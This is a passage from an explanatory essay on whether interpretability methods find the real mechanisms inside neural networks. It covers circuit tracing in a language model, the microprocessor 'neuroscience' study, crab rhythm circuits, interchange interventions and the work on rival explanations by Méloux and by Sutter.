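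They were also surprised to find that the model sometimes planned its rhymes in advance. When the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. In 25 other poems, they activated features for a word they chose at the same point, and the model ended the line with that word 70 per cent of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the substitute model may have lacked the right features.

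### How much the graphs cover

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the texts they tried. The examples they published are successes, which they call a biased sample, and even in those they think they captured only a small fraction of what the model does. The quarter is the share of texts for which the researchers judged that they had learned something, so it isn't comparable to the 95 per cent for modular addition, which measures how well a formula fits every output of one network.

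Some of what the graphs omit follows from the way the researchers build them:

- The substitute is not exact. For each text, the researchers add a correction for the difference between it and the original model, and nobody can interpret the correction.
- The graphs take the model's attention as given. They can show what happened once information had moved from one word to another, but not why the model moved it. When the model completed a French sentence asking for the opposite of "small", a crucial link between "opposite" and "large" seems to have run through attention, so the graph missed it.
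- A feature's label can hide detail. One of the features grouped under "Texas" responds mainly to texts about law and government there.

The interventions have limits too. To test whether the model handles "small" the same way in English, French and Chinese, the researchers replaced its features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English sentence. The model then gave a synonym in the right language in all three cases, so at least part of the circuit seems to be shared. But the researchers activated the new features at six times their normal strength, and the change began to work only at about four times. Craver, Glennan and Povich require the activity produced in an experiment to resemble what occurs naturally. By that standard, the experiment shows that these features can control the answer, but is weaker evidence that they normally do.

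Another problem is that some of the agreement between a graph and an intervention is automatic. The researchers hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so any effects they measure before that layer must match the graph's predictions. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. This problem has little effect on the Dallas experiment, because its main results are changes in the answer.

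In May 2025 Anthropic released tools for making such graphs of models whose weights are public, so outsiders can check the method on other models. The announcement, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), describes the graphs as only partly revealing a model's steps.

### Useful without being complete

Explaining a few of a model's answers well is not enough to show that the model is safe. Lindsey and colleagues hope their method will help with safety checks, but they warn that it could easily miss a dangerous process, so finding nothing wrong would be only slight evidence that the model is safe.

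Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a more discouraging conclusion about sparse autoencoders. The team, led by Neel Nanda, who had earlier reverse-engineered the network for modular addition, tested whether the autoencoders' features would help detect harmful requests to a chatbot. In March 2025 it reported that a *linear probe* did better, especially on kinds of request that were not in the training examples. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a layer's activations, with weights chosen to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The team then reduced its work on sparse autoencoders. In December 2025 it announced a broader change, from reverse-engineering networks as completely as possible to "pragmatic interpretability", in which researchers start from a practical problem and judge a method by whether it helps solve it.

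This does not show that the features are unreal, because a correct description of a part is not necessarily the best detector. The probe's success also does not explain the model's behaviour, since the model may not use the information the probe detects.

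## How can one tell that the mechanism found is the real one?

Goldbeter's model of the fly's clock reproduced the daily rhythm even though it left out many of the clock's parts, and a linear probe can detect harmful requests from information that the language model itself may not use. So an account of what happens inside a system can fit the evidence and still be wrong or badly incomplete. Researchers can find out how far to trust their methods by trying them on a system they already understand.

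### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, did this with the MOS 6502, the microprocessor mentioned earlier. The chip ran the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Another team had dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the silicon and traced 3,510 transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. Researchers could then simulate the chip accurately enough to run old games. Jonas and Kording treated the chip as an animal and three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours.

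Engineers know what a good explanation of the chip looks like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers from small stores called registers. The part that adds is made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors.

Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Disabling any one of 200 others stopped two games, and for another 186 it stopped only one. Disabling any of the rest made no difference.

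A hypothetical example shows how one of those 186 transistors could seem specialised for a single game. Suppose that disabling it stops the chip from carrying a 1 from the eights column to the sixteens column in binary addition. The chip still adds 9 and 5 correctly, but 9 + 8 comes out as 1 instead of 17. If Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that needs such large sums while starting up, only Donkey Kong will stop. A fourth game that also needs them would stop as well.

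Recording from the chip did not help much more. Some transistors switched more or less often depending on the brightness of the latest point on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. A statistical summary of all the transistors' activity revealed the chip's clock signal and the signal that switches it between reading and writing. Both signals are real, but they don't explain how the chip carries out an instruction.

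### What the defenders answer

Jonas and Kording see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on brains than on the chip. They agree that brains are noisier, slower and far more parallel, and that evolution doesn't produce designs the way engineers do. But many of the differences should make the chip easier to study. It has one type of transistor where the brain has hundreds of types of cell, and it does exactly the same thing every time.

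Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, criticize the practice of disabling one part at a time. Suppose units A and B do the same job, and a network scores 100 points if either works and 0 if neither does. Removing either one alone leaves the score at 100, so a researcher who tests them separately will conclude that both are useless. Fakhar and Hilgetag instead use the *Shapley value*, a measure from game theory. It starts with no units working, adds them in every possible order, and averages what each one contributes. A adds 100 points if it comes before B and none if it comes after, so its average contribution is 50, and the same is true of B.

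Fakhar and Hilgetag applied this to a small network that played Space Invaders. The network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random moves. Silencing one unit, neuron 0, hardly affected the score, yet cutting the connection from neuron 0 back to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. Presumably a neuron that can no longer inhibit itself disturbs the rest of the network more than a silent one does. When they disabled many combinations of units, they found that neuron 0 was the most important unit.

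This method corrects an error, but it measures how much a unit contributes, not what it does. A ranking of the chip's transistors would still not reveal that some of them form an adder. The chip also has more than six million pairs of transistors, so researchers could test only a sample of the larger combinations. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) responds to the chip study and calls for a summary of the computation that is both faithful and economical. A long table of contributions is not economical.

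Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), argue that researchers should first break a behaviour into its component processes through careful behavioural experiments, and only then look for the cells responsible. In their view, intervening on neurons tests causal claims but doesn't by itself provide understanding.

Jonas and Kording write that the effects of disabling parts of the chip would have been easier to interpret if it had repeated one arithmetic operation instead of running a whole game. They add that anyone who knew that such chips contain adders could have looked for one. Fly researchers already knew to look for a delay and a subtraction, because the 1956 model included both. The chip study is therefore strong evidence against disabling parts without a hypothesis about what they do, but weaker evidence against disabling parts at all.

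### One rhythm, millions of circuits

Even a biologist who knows all the parts of a system and how they connect may be unable to tell from its behaviour how strong each connection is. Much of the evidence comes from the *pyloric rhythm*, in which three groups of nerve cells fire in turn, repeatedly, to move stomach muscles in crabs and lobsters. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) describes a standard model of the circuit, in which three cells inhibit one another through seven connections.

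In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of such a circuit. Every version had the same three cells, but the connection strengths and each cell's mixture of ion channels varied. About 4 million versions fired in the right order. About 450,000, or 2 per cent of the total, also matched the timing that physiologists had recorded in real lobsters, and some of these had very different settings from one another.

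A more recent simulation, reported in *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026), had a similar result. In a set of model circuits with closely matching rhythms, seven of the 15 adjustable quantities varied over more than 94 per cent of their allowed range. In real crabs, too, the strength of some currents in the same identified cell differs severalfold from one animal to the next.

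This makes averages risky, as they were for the observers who counted photons. Suppose the rhythm needs two strengths whose product is 9. One crab has strengths of 1 and 9, and another has 9 and 1, so both produce the rhythm. A biologist who averages them gets 5 and 5, whose product is 25, and describes a circuit that would not produce it.

An intervention can reveal differences that do not show in normal behaviour. The table compares two invented cells. Each voltage is a weighted average, calculated as for the fly's T4 cells. In both cells, excitatory channels drive the voltage towards 0 millivolts, potassium channels towards −80 and a leak towards −60.

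| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Excitatory conductance | 1 | 3 |
| Potassium conductance | 3 | 9 |
| Leak conductance | 4 | 4 |
| Normal voltage | −60 mV | −60 mV |
| Voltage after a drug blocks the potassium channels | −48 mV | −34 mV |

The drug immediately reveals differences between the cells that their normal voltage does not show. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* makes the same point about whole circuits. If an experimenter injects current into a network of rhythmic cells, the resulting shifts in timing can reveal how strongly the cells are connected.

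All 450,000 successful circuits produce their rhythm by inhibition among the same three cells, so that explanation is correct for every one of them. The simulations cast doubt only on more detailed claims, such as the claim that the rhythm depends on one particular connection being strong.

### Swapping values between runs

Researchers can test a detailed claim about how a trained network works by predicting exactly which wrong answer an intervention should cause. In an *interchange intervention*, they run the network on two inputs, copy an internal activation from one run into the other, and let the calculation continue. Atticus Geiger and colleagues (2025) made this test part of a general theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated network.

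Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it adds the first two and then adds the third. She believes she has found the activation that stores the intermediate sum. To test this, she runs the network on (1, 2, 3), which normally gives 6, but replaces that activation with its value from a run on (4, 5, 6), where the intermediate sum should be 9. If she is right, the network should output 9 + 3 = 12.

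A result of 12 is encouraging but not enough, because the activation might instead store the sum of the *last* two numbers. In that case she would have copied in 5 + 6, and the output would be 1 + 11, also 12. She can tell the two possibilities apart by using a different second run.

| What the activation stores | Output after copying from (4, 5, 6) | Output after copying from (4, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
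| Sum of the first two numbers | 12 | 12 |
| Sum of the last two numbers | 12 | 15 |
| First number only | 9 | 9 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |

Researchers therefore make many such swaps and report how often the output matches the algorithm's prediction, which they call *interchange intervention accuracy*. This test is stricter than silencing a component, which Craver's mutual manipulability allows, because silencing may only show that the answer gets worse. The result was persuasive for the same reason when Lindsey and colleagues replaced "Texas" with "California".

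*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) explains the theory behind the test. An algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network if some map translates the network's internal states into the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

Researchers need the map because a variable may be spread over several units. In the earlier network with stripes and wheels, a picture with only wheels gave activations of 1 and 0, and one with only stripes gave 1 and 2. To transfer "stripes" to the wheels picture, a researcher first converts each pair of activations into a value for stripes and a value for wheels. She then replaces the wheels picture's value for stripes with the one from the stripes picture and converts the result back into activations. This gives 2 and 1, the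 activations for a picture with both. In larger networks, researchers usually train a computer to find such a map.

### Forty-five thousand explanations of a light switch

Several explanations can remain possible even when results on these tests are perfect. For example, the stairwell light is on when exactly one of two switches is up. A network might determine this by checking whether at least one switch is up and whether both are, or by checking whether only the first is up and whether only the second is.

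| Switches up | At least one? | Both? | Only the first? | Only the second? | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No | No | Off |
| First | Yes | No | Yes | No | On |
| Second | Yes | No | No | Yes | On |
| Both | Yes | Yes | No | No | Off |

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two middle layers of three units each to do this calculation. The network was small enough for them to search its possible explanations by computer. They first removed units and connections in every possible combination and found 85 smaller circuits that still gave the right answer every time.

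Then they looked for ways to read the units in each circuit as logic gates that together produced the right answer. They found an average of 536 such readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all. A circuit can have so many readings because a unit's activation has no built-in interpretation. If a unit's value is the number of switches that are up, out of two, then counting any value above 0 as "yes" makes it a detector for at least one switch being up, while counting only 2 as "yes" makes it a detector for both.

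Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two possible algorithms. They looked for groups of units that might store each algorithm's intermediate values and tested these groups with interchange interventions. In total, 159 ways of matching an algorithm to the network passed every test, including some for each algorithm.

The 85 circuits are less worrying than they sound, because a circuit that can do a calculation after everything else is removed may be only part of what does it in the intact network. A person can live with either kidney alone, but that doesn't give us two rival explanations of how her blood gets filtered, since her kidneys share the work. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, under which an explanation must also justify its omissions. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss, because the researchers tested them by intervening on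 the complete network.

More units made the problem worse. When Méloux and colleagues widened the middle layers from two units to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. Training one network to do several logical calculations at once reduced the numbers, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. A language model has to do many things at once, so it may have fewer rival explanations than its size suggests. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to large models, but think anyone who believes the results don't extend has to show why.

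They also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. Classical mechanics has two formulations that posit different things but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is convenient. This approach suits someone who only wants to predict or control a network. It is less satisfying for Craver, who wants the actual parts because they determine what will happen in untested conditions, where two algorithms that have given the same results so far may give different ones.

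### A map that does the work itself

Sutter and colleagues proved more generally that if researchers may use any map, however complicated, they can match almost any network to any algorithm for the task the network performs. The proof's most important assumptions are that each layer retains all the information about the input and that, for every possible output, each layer has some pattern of activations that can produce it.

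The example with three numbers shows roughly how this is possible. Suppose the network never computes 1 + 2. A sufficiently complicated map can still recover the input (1, 2, 3) from the activations, calculate 1 + 2 itself, and return 3 as if the network had computed it. When the researcher replaces this 3 with a 9, the map finds activations that make the network answer 12 and inserts them. The network then passes the test even though the map did the addition.

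This also happened in practice. Sutter and colleagues used sentences that mention two people and then say that one gave something to the other. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to somebody, the next word should be "Juana". They tested an algorithm whose one intermediate variable records the order of the names. With a complicated map, the algorithm matched Pythia language models perfectly, even when the models were untrained and had random weights. It also largely matched two small trained models that never learn the task.

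Simpler maps gave more sensible results. With a *linear* map, which can only combine activations by weighted sums, the match was poor at first and improved as the model learned the task. Allowing only linear maps could therefore help avoid empty explanations, but it would miss some information, because there is good evidence that networks also store information in other ways. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be.

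One of their experiments suggests a partial remedy, which is to test the map on examples that differ from the training examples in a way that matters. When they trained a complicated map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, it mostly failed. A map that had captured how the model handles names in general should have worked on the new ones. New examples of the same kind are not a sufficient test, because the maps in their other experiments did work on those.

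### Meaningful features in random networks

Sparse autoencoders have a related problem. To judge a feature, researchers often ask a language model to describe it from texts in which it is active, then check whether the description predicts when it will be active in other texts. Heap and colleagues showed in 2025 that scores on this test can be high even for random structure (cited in Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*).

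One likely reason is that the texts themselves have structure. A network with random weights still responds to the word "cat" in much the same way each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for cats even though the network has learned nothing about them. The description of the feature may be accurate, but it isn't evidence of anything that training produced.

Joshi and colleagues point out that researchers in other fields have made similar mistakes when testing many hypotheses at once. In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found spots in its brain that seemed to respond. If a scan covers 10,000 spots, and each has a one in a thousand chance of seeming active by accident, about ten will. Brain researchers have standard corrections for this and can compare their results with chance. One can make a similar comparison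 for a trained neural network by applying the same method to an untrained one.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues think many mistakes in interpretability come from answering one question and claiming to have answered another. They sort questions using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and apply it to how a language model refuses harmful requests.

| Question | What researchers do | What they may conclude |
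|---|---|---|
| Do the activations differ when the model refuses? | Record them for many requests | Refusals are predictable from this layer |
| Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervene and compare | The intervention works under the conditions tested |
| Would a certain change have made the model refuse this particular request? | Establish what would have happened in this one case | The change would have worked in this case |

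A researcher can show that an intervention changes how often the model refuses without showing that she has found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the intervention will work against new tricks for getting around it. By this standard, sparse autoencoders provide only the kind of evidence in the first row, and experiments that remove a circuit only the kind in the second.

Joshi and colleagues consider claims about single cases especially hard to verify. Some of these claims, though, are easier to test in neural networks than in patients. A doctor can't both give a person a drug and withhold it at the same moment, but a researcher can rerun the same request with one activation changed. It is harder to find out what would have happened if the model had not recognised a request as harmful, because researchers may not know which change in the activations corresponds to that.

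They also want researchers to state which explanations their evidence cannot tell apart. An experimenter who measures only the input and output of two linear filters in series can report both time constants, provided she adds that their order is unknown. Similarly, if every cheerful text in a sample is about holidays and every gloomy one is about taxes, no method can separate a model's feature for mood from its feature for topic. Collecting more such texts would not help, and the researcher would need to add some gloomy texts about holidays.

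Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, reach similar conclusions from the history of neuroscience. They ask researchers to treat even the choice of parts, such as units, features or circuits, as a hypothesis. They also distinguish the information a part contains from the information the system uses. For example, scientists can read an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of this activity predicts how people will categorise the object.

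They also distinguish showing that a part matters from showing what it does. When experimenters temporarily silence a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, they disrupt the bird's singing at once, but if they destroy the region permanently, the bird soon recovers its song. The sudden silencing had upset other regions, so it exaggerated the silenced region's role. By contrast, when researchers remove one of a language model's attention components, later components partly compensate, which can make the missing part seem less important than it was.

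Hu and colleagues recommend comparing different interventions to find out how several parts work together. Mice waiting to make a movement have preparatory activity in both halves of the brain. When experimenters briefly silenced this activity on one side, it quickly returned to normal, but when they silenced both sides, it did not recover before the wait ended. Only the two results together show that either side can maintain the movement plan and restore it in the other.

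Hu and colleagues add that researchers should check which parts of an explanation hold across different networks. Autoencoders trained separately on the same model may find different individual features even when their sets of features cover much the same range of activity, so a claim about the whole set is safer than a claim about one feature. The same caution applies to the crab's stomach circuit, which keeps the same arrangement while the strengths of its connections vary between animals.

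These proposals would prevent many overstatements, but they don't provide a way to choose among the 159 matches that Méloux and colleagues found. They would require the researcher to acknowledge all 159 and then look for an experiment in which the matches predict different results. Zhong and colleagues found such an experiment for modular addition, where the Clock and Pizza algorithms predict different scores even when they give the same answers.

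### Parts that somebody else has already found

Biologists face most of these difficulties too. Animals compensate for damage, their cells carry information that may go unused downstream, and different settings can produce the same rhythm.

The problem with unrestricted maps hardly arises in a biology laboratory. A fly researcher can't define a part as any combination of all the cells' voltages, calculate a new pattern and write it back into the brain. Instead, she silences T4 cells, which anatomists had identified by their shape long before anyone could test what they do. Her definition of the part therefore doesn't come from the experiment that is supposed to confirm it. But when researchers train a map to maximise interchange accuracy, the definition of the part and the evidence for it come from the same kind of experiment.

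Wiring also narrows the choice of candidate mechanisms much more in a fly than in many artificial networks. A T4 cell connects to only a few types of cell, so a map of connections eliminated most candidates for its inputs. In many artificial networks, each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, so only the sizes of the weights distinguish important connections from unimportant ones.

Researchers who study artificial neural networks can randomize a model's connections and check whether the proposed mechanism still seems to be there. Sutter and colleagues did this with language models and learned that a perfect score could come from the map used to match the mechanism to the model. Biologists have no equivalent control, because nobody can make a second fly with the same cells but random connections between them.
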